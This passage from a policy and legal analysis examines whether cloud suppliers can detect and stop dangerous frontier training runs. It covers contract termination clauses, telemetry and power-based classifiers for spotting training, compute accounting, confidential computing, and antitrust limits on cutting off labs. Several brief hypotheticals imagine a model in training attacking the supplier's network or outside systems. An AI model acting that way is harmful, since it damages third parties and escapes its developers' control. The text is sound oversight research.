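A longer cure period would postpone termination. With a 60-day period, CoreWeave could not end Meta's service until day 61, with 40 days of training left. Meta, which is responsible for exporting its data before the contract ends, would also have more time to copy its latest checkpoint to another data center.

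CoreWeave might prefer to report the matter to the authorities, because a binding order from its regulator would let it suspend either customer that same day. But both contracts restrict what it may tell them. CoreWeave can disclose a customer's confidential information when a court or the law requires it, but has no general right to volunteer it. It could argue that the whistleblower's report falls under the exception for information that a third party was free to share, but an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement probably wasn't free to share it. The caps on damages in both contracts do not apply to breaches of confidentiality, so a wrongful disclosure could be expensive. The whistleblower may therefore be better placed than CoreWeave to alert a regulator.

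CoreWeave could also disconnect OpenAI in breach of the contract. OpenAI could then ask a New York court to order CoreWeave to restore service, and could sue for damages. The general cap on damages, which CoreWeave redacted, does not apply to willful misconduct, and neither does the ban on claims for lost revenue. New York courts do not always treat a deliberate breach as willful misconduct, and CoreWeave could argue that it had acted to protect the public. Still, it could not be sure in advance how much it would have to pay.

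Wrongfully suspending Meta's service would probably cost the supplier less. The Meta contract excludes claims for lost profits and business interruption. It has no visible exception for willful misconduct, although one sentence in that part is redacted.

The type of danger would also matter. If the model had crossed a threshold for hacking and was attacking CoreWeave's systems, CoreWeave could suspend Meta on day 1 without waiting for a cure period. Even then, it would have no right to suspend OpenAI. If Anthropic were training the model on SpaceXAI's servers after the initial contract period, SpaceXAI could end the agreement on about day 91 just by giving notice on day 1.

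### Contracts with other suppliers

Companies have disclosed some clauses from a few other large compute contracts. These mostly help the customer leave if the supplier fails to deliver, and none mentions dangerous training.

Microsoft rents chips from Nebius, a neocloud, at a data center in New Jersey. Either company can terminate for a material breach that the other does not fix within 60 days, according to Verdict, a business news site. This cure period is a useful comparison for the CoreWeave contracts, whose cure periods are secret. Microsoft can also cancel an individual block of capacity if Nebius delivers it late and has no substitute. The terms that Verdict described give Nebius no matching right to withdraw a block if it objects to how Microsoft uses it.

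The payment terms give Nebius another reason to keep the machines running, because it would risk some of Microsoft's upfront payments if it withheld capacity that Microsoft had ordered. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026) reported that Microsoft would pay up to $17.39 billion, including about $6.96 billion upfront. The upfront payments depend on Nebius deploying the chips in nine stages and making them available.

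Microsoft has a similar contract worth about $9.7 billion with IREN, a data center company in Texas. TechInformed reported that Microsoft pays 20 percent of the price of each block in advance and receives it back as credit after the 24th month. Microsoft can end the contract if IREN misses its delivery dates, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Signs $9.7 Billion AI Compute Deal With IREN*. In both cases the customer is a cloud company, which may use the chips for its own models or rent them to a lab. If IREN or Nebius stopped the service, it could interrupt a training run by a lab it had no contract with.

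Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel their equipment leases except in a default, according to Anthropic's draft prospectus, as reported by KSL. Broadcom could therefore end a lease over safety only if the safety problem counted as a default, which is unlikely unless the lease specifically included it. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest rate on new notes rises from 9 to 13 percent during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". The higher rate would make Anthropic's chips more expensive but would not stop a training run.

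Several of Anthropic's other suppliers could fail to provide capacity for reasons unrelated to safety. Nscale, a neocloud, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money for its data centers. Cape Fear Advisors noted that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another neocloud, ends if Lambda does not secure a lease on a site. A supplier that wanted to slow Anthropic down could use such a condition as an excuse, though Nscale at least would have to show that it had tried to raise the money.

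### What the public contracts leave out

The two CoreWeave contracts may not contain all the rules that apply to OpenAI and Meta. Each order that either company places overrides its main contract if the two conflict, and CoreWeave treats the terms of orders as confidential. An order could add or remove a right to suspend a particular run. CoreWeave also redacted a sentence immediately after the termination clause in OpenAI's contract, and that sentence might add another ground for termination or limit the existing ones.

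The companies may have changed the terms since they signed. OpenAI's latest deal with CoreWeave came four months after the May contract, and a different contract may cover their first deal, from March 2025. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, an index of CoreWeave's filed contracts, includes a separate 14-page master services agreement but does not identify the customer.

Much less information is available about the hyperscalers. Anthropic did not publish its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft when it filed its prospectus. According to Rijo's inventory, the filing's 33 exhibits include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom and one chip lease, all heavily redacted, but no cloud service agreement. The summary in the prospectus covers when Anthropic can leave and what it has to pay, but not when the three suppliers can suspend service or whether Anthropic would still owe the minimum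 payments if they did. Zinner noted only that the Google and Amazon minimums have "certain adjustments and exceptions".

All three suppliers would still have reason to avoid an unjustified suspension, because Anthropic could leave if the suspension were a serious breach and the supplier refused to restore service.

Outsiders do not always know that a contract exists. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and data center hosts. Both sides had named each other in only four. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, for example, but its prospectus does not mention Akamai. OpenAI's contracts are even harder to trace, though some become public through its suppliers. Cerebras, a chip maker preparing to go public, disclosed an agreement with OpenAI worth more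 than $20 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*.

CoreWeave's concessions to OpenAI are weak evidence of what Amazon, Google or Microsoft has agreed to, because they have many more customers than CoreWeave and less need to accept a lab's terms. They may well have kept broader rights to suspend service. Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that suppliers' compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". But companies list many remote risks in a prospectus, and this one could just as easily refer to shortages or bankruptcies as to a supplier's decision to stop a dangerous run.

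## Can a supplier tell what a customer is training?

A cloud company can usually tell that a large customer is training a model, and it can estimate the size of the run from its billing records. It cannot tell from those records whether the model is dangerous. To find out, it would need information from the lab, the lab's employees or someone who has tested the model. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also stops CoreWeave from collecting some of the data its equipment could provide.

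Sometimes a supplier knows in advance that a customer plans to train models, as CoreWeave did with its latest OpenAI deal. But CoreWeave can't learn from a general plan when a particular run will start, how large it will be or what the model will be able to do.

### Spotting a training run

Cloud companies collect a lot of technical data to bill customers and keep their machines working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines which of these data could help a supplier check what its customers are doing. The table summarizes its findings.

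| Data | What they show | Does the supplier have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly falsify them |
| Readings for a whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Readings for each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some suppliers collect them |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | Not normally |

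Billing records alone are a strong clue to what a customer is doing. Few customers need tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for months, and those that do are probably training or serving large models. Power and network readings help distinguish the two. In a large training run, the chips are busy almost all the time and exchange data with one another in regular patterns, but send little to the internet. Machines serving users exchange data with the internet all day, and their workload changes with demand. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that the companies often already used this kind of data to improve their services.

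A supplier could automate the check with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort jobs into types. Heim and colleagues cited one that could identify which of ten designs an AI job used with 95 percent accuracy. They doubted it would do as well in a commercial data center, because researchers had run most of the example jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if the supplier had to report suspicious customers to a regulator.

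Newer classifiers are more accurate. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip, from a laptop card to the B200, a data center chip. Their classifier learned from some of the jobs and separated training from other work in the rest with 98.2 percent accuracy. It also worked well on chip types it hadn't learned from, as long as nobody had disguised the job.

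Even this classifier would raise many false alarms at a busy cloud company, because it mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. Suppose a supplier checks 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training runs. It would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three out of four alarms would be wrong. The supplier could avoid most of these errors by checking only the customers that rent enough chips for a large run. Few do, and the supplier can ask them about anything unclear.

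The supplier can also measure power from outside the chip, which is useful if the customer controls the software that reports the chip's own readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was recognizable mainly because power use drops briefly at the end of each step, while the chip updates the model's weights.

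These classifiers need examples of training to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used recordings of only the permitted work, which in this test was inference and idling, and had software flag anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the samples that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A supplier could use this method to check a customer that claims only to serve users. But Kimpson tested it on one chip with a very small model, and it works only if the original recordings are complete and genuine.

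Simulations suggest that training can be detected from a whole data center's power use. Chips in a training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter that takes at least two readings a second. From five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Other work with a similar cycle could also trigger a detection, because the method relies only on the rhythm. An operator that used batteries to smooth these swings, perhaps to protect the grid, might unintentionally make training harder to detect.

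The experiments on real hardware used at most eight chips together, while a large lab's run uses tens of thousands. Large runs are probably easier to recognize because they also produce distinctive network traffic. Rahman and Tajdari found that disguised training sometimes fooled their classifier on a single chip, but almost never when several chips worked together.

The bigger difficulty may be that training is changing, since much of post-training is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifiers that distinguish training from inference may become less reliable as the two grow more alike. A supplier might therefore recognize a model's pre-training but miss a later round of training that teaches it to find weaknesses in software.

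### Estimating the size of the run

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has done. The simplest method needs only the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed the customer actually uses, and the time. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, uses them at 40 percent of that speed, and trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

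100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The US government once used such a threshold. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The run in the example would have passed the threshold after 29 days and finished at about three times that level.

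Billing records would be enough to show that the lab could easily have passed the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, even if the supplier does not know exactly how efficiently the lab uses the chips. To stay below the threshold over the 90 days, the lab would have to run the chips at less than 13 percent of their full speed, which would waste a lot of money.

Smaller clusters can also reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of this size would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent of full speed. That estimate looks too high, because an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision labs commonly use for training. At 34 percent of that speed, about 38,000 chips could finish the run in 90 days.

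The result is an upper limit on the customer's total computation, which may have been split among several uses. The lab in the example could have trained one model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP or ten models with a tenth as much each. It might also have used some of the chips for inference. Network data can help a supplier tell one large run from several smaller ones, because chips exchange results at every step within a run but have little reason to communicate across runs. But a supplier sees only its own machines, so a run spread over several suppliers is harder to detect.

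The supplier could get a more exact figure from counters inside the chips that record how many operations they perform. It could also measure how much data moves in and out of the chips' memory. Power readings are less helpful. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation a machine could have done, partly because the energy used per operation varies so much.

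### Judging whether the model is dangerous

Suppose two companies each rent 20,000 chips for two months. One trains a model to generate videos, and the other trains a model on virology research. Both keep their chips busy and use similar amounts of power. The supplier's records could look almost the same for both, though only the second model is likely to help someone make a biological weapon.

A model's capabilities depend largely on its training data and post-training, and the supplier's records show very little about either. The size of the run is a rough guide to the risk because, as Heim and colleagues pointed out, new capabilities are likely to appear first in models that take a lot of compute to train. But a small specialized model may be more dangerous than a large general one. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequence data,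 such as DNA. A supplier could not have told from its billing records whether this rule applied to a customer.

Safeguards are at least as hard for a supplier to see. A lab might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, which takes little compute compared with the main training run, or plan to screen users' requests with a separate program after release. Neither would noticeably change the main run's power use or network traffic. Tests for dangerous capabilities are mostly inference, so they would look much like any other use of the model.

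Even if the supplier could read the customer's code and data, it would often struggle to judge how dangerous a model is, because nobody can reliably tell what a model can do from its weights alone. The supplier would need to test a checkpoint, with help from experts in fields such as biology and hacking. Heim and colleagues concluded that suppliers could not check details such as which training data a lab used, or whether it ran a particular test, without direct access to its code and data. They considered such access unacceptable because it would harm customers' confidentiality.

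The supplier therefore depends on information from others. Labs and outside testers often publish evaluations of a model's capabilities, but usually only when the lab releases the model, after the main training run is over. These evaluations are more useful for judging the next run. If a lab's latest model came close to the lab's own danger threshold for biological weapons, and the lab then ordered several times as many chips to train the next model, the supplier would have good reason to ask about safeguards before training started.

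Incident reports can also warn suppliers. If criminals used a lab's released model to attack hospitals, the lab's suppliers would know that its safeguards had failed at least once. Most such reports concern finished models, but a model with internet access might attack an outside system during training. The victim could trace the attack to the supplier's internet addresses and complain. The supplier could then check which customer was using those addresses at the time.

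A whistleblower at the lab is the most likely source of specific information about a run in progress. Heim and colleagues suggested a whistleblower scheme for cases where the cloud company and the lab are the same firm or close partners, because both would profit from fast progress and might agree to hide a problem. This concern applies to Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic and have invested in it.

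The supplier could check only part of a whistleblower's claims. In the earlier example of a warning about biological weapons, CoreWeave could confirm from its records that the customer was using enough chips for a large training run. To confirm what the model could do, it would need the customer's cooperation or test results from the whistleblower.

### What CoreWeave's contracts let it see

CoreWeave has agreed to much stricter limits on monitoring OpenAI than on monitoring Meta.

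| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the customer's data | Only to comply with the law or a binding legal demand | Only to provide the service or as the law requires |
| Assessing the data for specific legal requirements | No obligation "(or right)" | No obligation |
| Statistics | Only on CoreWeave's own performance | May monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics |
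| Security | Must watch its own systems for break-ins and suspicious activity | May access information to investigate security risks and fraud |

Section 4(a) of the OpenAI contract protects everything OpenAI uploads, creates, changes or stores in its part of the service, including its training code, checkpoints and test results. Under section 4(d), CoreWeave has no right to assess this material to find out whether specific legal requirements apply to it. If a new law restricted training on certain biological data, CoreWeave could not search OpenAI's files for such data on suspicion alone.

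Section 4(i) limits the technical data that CoreWeave may collect, but CoreWeave can compile statistics about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and "capacity utilization". The contract does not define that last term, which could mean the share of servers in use or how heavily each chip is used. CoreWeave already knows how many servers it has supplied, and either measure would help it estimate how much computation OpenAI had done.

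A classifier would be harder to justify. The statistics must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's confidential information, which the contract defines to include technical and business information that CoreWeave obtains "through inspection or observation". That probably covers the fact that OpenAI had started training a new model. CoreWeave may collect some power and network readings to keep the service running, but OpenAI could object if CoreWeave used them to work out what OpenAI was training. Section 3(c) also forbids CoreWeave from trying to work out the source code or underlying algorithms of OpenAI's software.

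CoreWeave has more freedom to look for security problems. Section 4(g) requires it to monitor its own systems for break-in attempts and other suspicious activity, so it might notice a model that was attacking its network. OpenAI must also make reasonable efforts to tell CoreWeave about certain security incidents, such as unauthorized access to CoreWeave's confidential information, within 72 hours of learning of them. If a model in training gained such access, CoreWeave could ask OpenAI for details. CoreWeave would be unlikely to learn about a biological danger this way.

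Section 6(c) of Meta's contract is much broader. CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use of the service and compile performance data, as long as the resulting statistics do not include Meta's own data. This probably allows CoreWeave to run a classifier on power and network readings. It may use the statistics for any internal business purpose if they do not identify Meta or its confidential information. CoreWeave could therefore use them to improve a general classifier, but Meta might object if CoreWeave used them as evidence in a dispute over a particular run.

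Section 3(d) of Meta's contract lets CoreWeave access information, and disclose it to a government body, when it needs to investigate a credible security risk to its systems. The section also covers "fraud, security or technical issues", without specifying whose security. CoreWeave could try to use this wording to investigate a model that was attacking other companies. As with AWS's security clause, CoreWeave would have a weaker case if the danger were biological. Where the law allows, it must give Meta reasonable notice first.

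### Bare-metal servers

The type of service also affects what a supplier can see. In much of the cloud, customers rent virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but may share the same hardware. The supplier divides up that hardware using a program called a hypervisor. Because the supplier controls the hypervisor, it may be able to measure how heavily each customer is using the hardware without asking the customer to install anything.

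OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is for bare-metal servers, which normally have no hypervisor from the supplier. OpenAI controls the operating system and the software that reads the chips' internal counters. CoreWeave can still observe the machines from outside, through power supplies, cooling equipment and network switches. It may also get basic readings from a small management computer built into each server, which technicians use to find faults.

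This makes Rahman and Tajdari's method less dependable for CoreWeave. They assumed that a cloud customer could not interfere with the host's operating system, but a bare-metal customer may be able to switch off the readings or falsify them. The power-cable method avoids this problem because CoreWeave controls the electricity supply and could install its own sensors. However, section 4(i) of the contract does not clearly allow CoreWeave to collect such data for this purpose.

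Meta's contract covers a wider range of services, including some in which CoreWeave manages part of the software. If CoreWeave manages the system that assigns jobs to machines, for example, it may be able to see when each job starts and how many machines it uses. If Meta takes only bare-metal servers, CoreWeave would see about as much as it does with OpenAI but would have more freedom to use that information.

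### Confidential computing

Some chips can protect a customer's code and data even from the company that runs the data center. They keep both in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the supplier's software cannot read. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do some data center processors from Intel and AMD. Cloud companies sell it as "confidential computing".

A supplier can still count the chips, measure their power use and see how much data passes between machines. But it can no longer inspect the protected code and data, even if its contract allows it. A lab might want this protection to stop a dishonest data center technician from stealing its model.

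The same technology could also help a supplier verify relevant properties of a job without direct access to the customer's code or data, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. In a typical system, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The supplier can check the signature to confirm that the chip is running a particular program.

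A lab could use this to prove that it had tested a model for biological weapons knowledge. The lab and the supplier would first agree on a testing program. The lab would then run the program on a checkpoint inside the protected area, and the chip would sign a record of the program, the checkpoint's fingerprint and the score. The supplier would learn the score without seeing the model. Heim and colleagues suggested that labs could also prove whether they had trained on a particular dataset.

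This would give the supplier much better evidence than power readings, but a signed result could still understate a model's abilities if the questions were poor or the lab had not tried hard to bring those abilities out. The lab could also test an early checkpoint and keep training, so the supplier would need to ask for new results at regular intervals. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

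The lab would also have to agree to take part. The published text of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave does not require OpenAI to provide signed test results or any other evidence about a model's capabilities. CoreWeave could ask for such a commitment when OpenAI next wants to order more capacity.

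## Does the law limit a supplier's freedom to cut off a lab?

The most likely legal claim against a supplier that stops a lab's training run is breach of contract. If the contract allows the cut-off, US competition law rarely prevents a supplier from acting alone, even if it also builds rival models. Suppliers that agreed with one another to cut off a lab would face much greater legal risk, because US courts do not accept public safety as an excuse for an agreement that suppresses competition. EU law restrains dominant suppliers somewhat more than US law does, but its new cloud rules mainly help customers leave their provider.

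### Breach of contract

New York law governs both of CoreWeave's published contracts. If CoreWeave wrongly ended one, the customer could claim enough money to be as well off as if CoreWeave had kept its promise. Much of this would be the extra cost of replacement chips. Suppose a lab has a year left on 50,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour and has to pay $4 elsewhere:

50,000 × 8,760 hours × $1 = $438 million

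If the supplier could have ended the contract anyway on 90 days' notice, a court would usually count only the losses from those 90 days, and the claim would fall to $108 million. The lab also has to take reasonable steps to limit its losses, so it can't leave its engineers idle and bill the supplier for the delay.

The lab would find it harder to recover the profits it expected from the unfinished model. In *Kenford v. County of Erie* (1986), a company sought 20 years of lost profits from running a stadium that the county had promised but never built. New York's highest court refused to award those profits because nobody could estimate them with reasonable certainty. A lab with several years of sales would have better evidence than the stadium company did, but it would still be guessing how well a new model would sell.

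OpenAI's contract lifts the general cap on damages for willful misconduct, so the damages it could recover depend heavily on what "willful" means. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software company deliberately stopped work on a contract because it was losing money. The contract removed the limit on damages for "willful acts", but the same New York court held that this covered only conduct meant to harm the other side. The ruling would support CoreWeave's public-safety argument, though OpenAI would answer that CoreWeave intended to interrupt OpenAI's business.

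### Getting the chips switched back on

A lab in the middle of a training run would probably care more about regaining access to its chips than about damages. It could ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial. To get one in New York, the lab must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that being denied the order would hurt it more than the order would hurt the supplier.

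A shortage of chips would help a lab seeking a court order to make its supplier keep serving it. Courts normally expect a customer to buy elsewhere and claim the difference in price, but a lab can't do that if nobody else has 50,000 connected chips to rent. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, a federal court in Florida ordered Gulf Oil to keep supplying Eastern Air Lines with jet fuel at the contract price, partly because the airline could not easily replace it. Other customers have failed to get such orders, including the social network Parler against Amazon in 2021.

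Evidence of danger would help the supplier most at this stage. Even a judge who thought the supplier had probably broken the contract might refuse to order it to restart a run if the model seemed likely to help someone make a biological weapon. The judge could instead order the supplier to return the lab's checkpoints, which would be a small burden on the supplier and let the lab continue elsewhere. If the supplier had only a vague suspicion, the lab might regain access to the chips within days or weeks.

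### The duty of good faith

Every New York contract includes an implied duty of good faith, which bars a company from using its discretion under the contract arbitrarily or irrationally. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), a testing company refused to release a student's college entrance exam score because it suspected that someone else had taken the exam for him. It had promised to consider any evidence he sent, but largely ignored proof that he had been in the room. The court ordered the company to consider the evidence, but did not order it to release the score.

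A supplier that suspends a lab for safety reasons would therefore be wise to read the lab's reply and record why it disagrees. This applies even to CoreWeave, although its "sole discretion" to suspend Meta for security reasons gives it considerable leeway.

The duty doesn't cancel rights that the contract clearly gives. New York courts generally let a company use a right to terminate for convenience for any reason, even one the other side thinks is foolish. The duty also can't restore a right that a supplier bargained away, so CoreWeave couldn't rely on the duty to suspend OpenAI.

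### One supplier acting alone

US competition law generally lets a company choose its customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the government prosecuted a soap maker for refusing to sell to shops that undercut its recommended prices. The Supreme Court held that a company acting alone could refuse to deal with anyone, unless it was trying to create or maintain a monopoly.

*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) is the main exception. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales and had no convincing reason to do so except to hurt its rival.

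The Supreme Court later limited this exception. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it rejected a claim that Verizon had illegally given rivals poor access to its telephone network, and described *Aspen* as at or near the limit of what the law forbids. A federal appeals court went further in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), requiring proof that the refusal made no business sense except as a way to harm competition.

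Suppose Google cut off Anthropic during a training run, citing a biological danger. Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's, so Anthropic could accuse Google of using safety as a pretext. As in *Aspen*, Google would be ending a profitable relationship with a competitor. Giving up revenue for safety can look much like giving it up to hurt a rival, so Google would need convincing evidence of the danger.

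Google's best evidence would be a written safety rule that it already applied to Gemini. A court would be more suspicious if Google had trained a similar model of its own, or had immediately used the chips Anthropic had been using to do so.

Anthropic would also have to show that Google had monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of getting it. This would be difficult because Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. A&O Shearman's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* reports that in December 2025 a federal judge in Washington state dismissed claims against a cloud company, partly because the plaintiff had not shown that the company was likely to monopolize cloud computing. The judge allowed the plaintiff to try again. Anthropic might define the market more narrowly, as large blocks of connected AI chips available at short notice,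 but it would still need to prove Google's power over that market.

Courts sometimes let claims of this kind proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025) reported that a judge let the data company Particle Health pursue monopolization claims against Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software. Epic is much more powerful in its market than any one cloud company is in cloud computing.

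In the closest case involving an AI lab, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that an exclusivity clause kept OpenAI from buying compute elsewhere, "squeezing" its supply and raising prices, according to *Antitrust Lawsuit Claims Microsoft Has Artificially Inflated ChatGPT Prices*. In September 2026 the judge dismissed the antitrust claim over the exclusive deal but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. A supplier that cut off a lab while also forbidding it to use other suppliers would be in a weaker legal position than one that left the lab free to buy elsewhere.

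### Several suppliers acting together

Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed not to rent chips to a lab until it paused a dangerous training run. The three compete to sell cloud capacity, so the lab could accuse them of a group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. The lab would not have to prove that any of them had a monopoly.

US courts condemn some group boycotts automatically. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court reserved this treatment mainly for groups that have market power or control something their target needs to compete. Large suppliers of scarce chips might well qualify. Otherwise, a court would apply the "rule of reason", weighing the boycott's harms and benefits to competition.

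Safety doesn't easily count as such a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favor of competition, and the engineers could not replace that policy with their own view of public safety. The suppliers could argue that their case is different because they would be withholding chips from one dangerous project and would still compete on price. But the lab would reply that the suppliers had agreed to keep a competing model off the market.

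A customer that wins an antitrust case can recover three times its losses, plus legal fees. The $438 million loss in the earlier example would become about $1.3 billion in damages, and the usual liability caps in a cloud contract might not protect the suppliers.

Suppliers have more freedom to share facts than to agree on what to do about them. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement companies to exchange information about customers who might be defrauding them, because each company decided for itself whether to sell. Cloud companies could defend sharing reports of dangerous training in a similar way, if their contracts allowed disclosure. That defense would fail if they also promised one another to act on the reports.

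Suppliers could also ask an independent body to write a safety standard and then each decide whether to apply it, but the process would have to be fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic electrical pipe out of a fire-safety code. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable even though the code dealt with safety.

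### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

A current lawsuit may show how courts treat safety agreements among AI companies. On September 18, 2026, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The subscribers, who want to represent paying subscribers across the country, argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so made subscriptions less valuable.

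The plaintiffs rely heavily on public statements. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to cooperate on a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by AI company employees about the pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

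Public support for an idea is weaker evidence than a signed agreement, and the plaintiffs will probably have to show that the companies made some commitment. But courts can infer an agreement from conduct, such as competitors acting on a public invitation. The case is less than three months old, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the claims yet.

Huamani reported that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing its own work for safety reasons. They would presumably also object less to a supplier that cut off a lab on its own initiative. But Google and SpaceXAI both rent chips to Anthropic. If they agreed with each other to withhold those chips, the agreement would be more specific than anything in the September statements, and Anthropic could show a direct loss.

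### A safety exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. The request may have grown since then. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

The government has been unsympathetic to AI companies' calls for an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson's personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. The administration's phrase in the Law360 headline, "moat-digging", implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao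 (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also criticized the request, calling it a ruse.

Most of the experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One thought that a standard-setting organization could deal with safety under existing law. Another, citing the *Professional Engineers* decision, doubted that regulators could weigh safety against competition. A third was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without names, and they are opinions, not predictions of how a court would rule.

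Other specialists also see room for joint safety work without a full antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more of this work than the debate suggests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is more concerned that fear of antitrust enforcement deters useful work such as joint testing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked regulators for explicit safe harbors, which are rules describing conduct that regulators will not challenge.

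The FTC and the Justice Department could add such rules to their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000. They asked for comments in February 2026 and were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Even favorable guidelines would not bind the courts or stop customers from suing. A waiver for conversations among labs would also do little to protect suppliers that wanted to withhold chips together.

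### Dominant suppliers in the EU

EU law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and refusing to supply a customer can be an abuse. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has been stricter about this than US courts. In *United Brands* (1978), it held that the dominant seller of Chiquita bananas could not cut off a long-standing distributor for joining a rival brand's advertising campaign. The distributor's orders had been normal, and the court found the punishment disproportionate.

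A new customer usually has a weaker claim than an existing one. In *Bronner* (1998), a small newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The court held that the small newspaper would have to show that the network was indispensable, that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the small newspaper, and that the rival had no objective reason to refuse.

But the court relaxed this test in 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for cars. The app's owner did not have to show that Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had designed it for other companies' apps. A lab could make the same argument about a cloud service, which exists to serve outside customers. The court also accepted that a real threat to the platform's security could justify a refusal. This defense, like the security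 clauses in cloud contracts, might not cover a biological danger.

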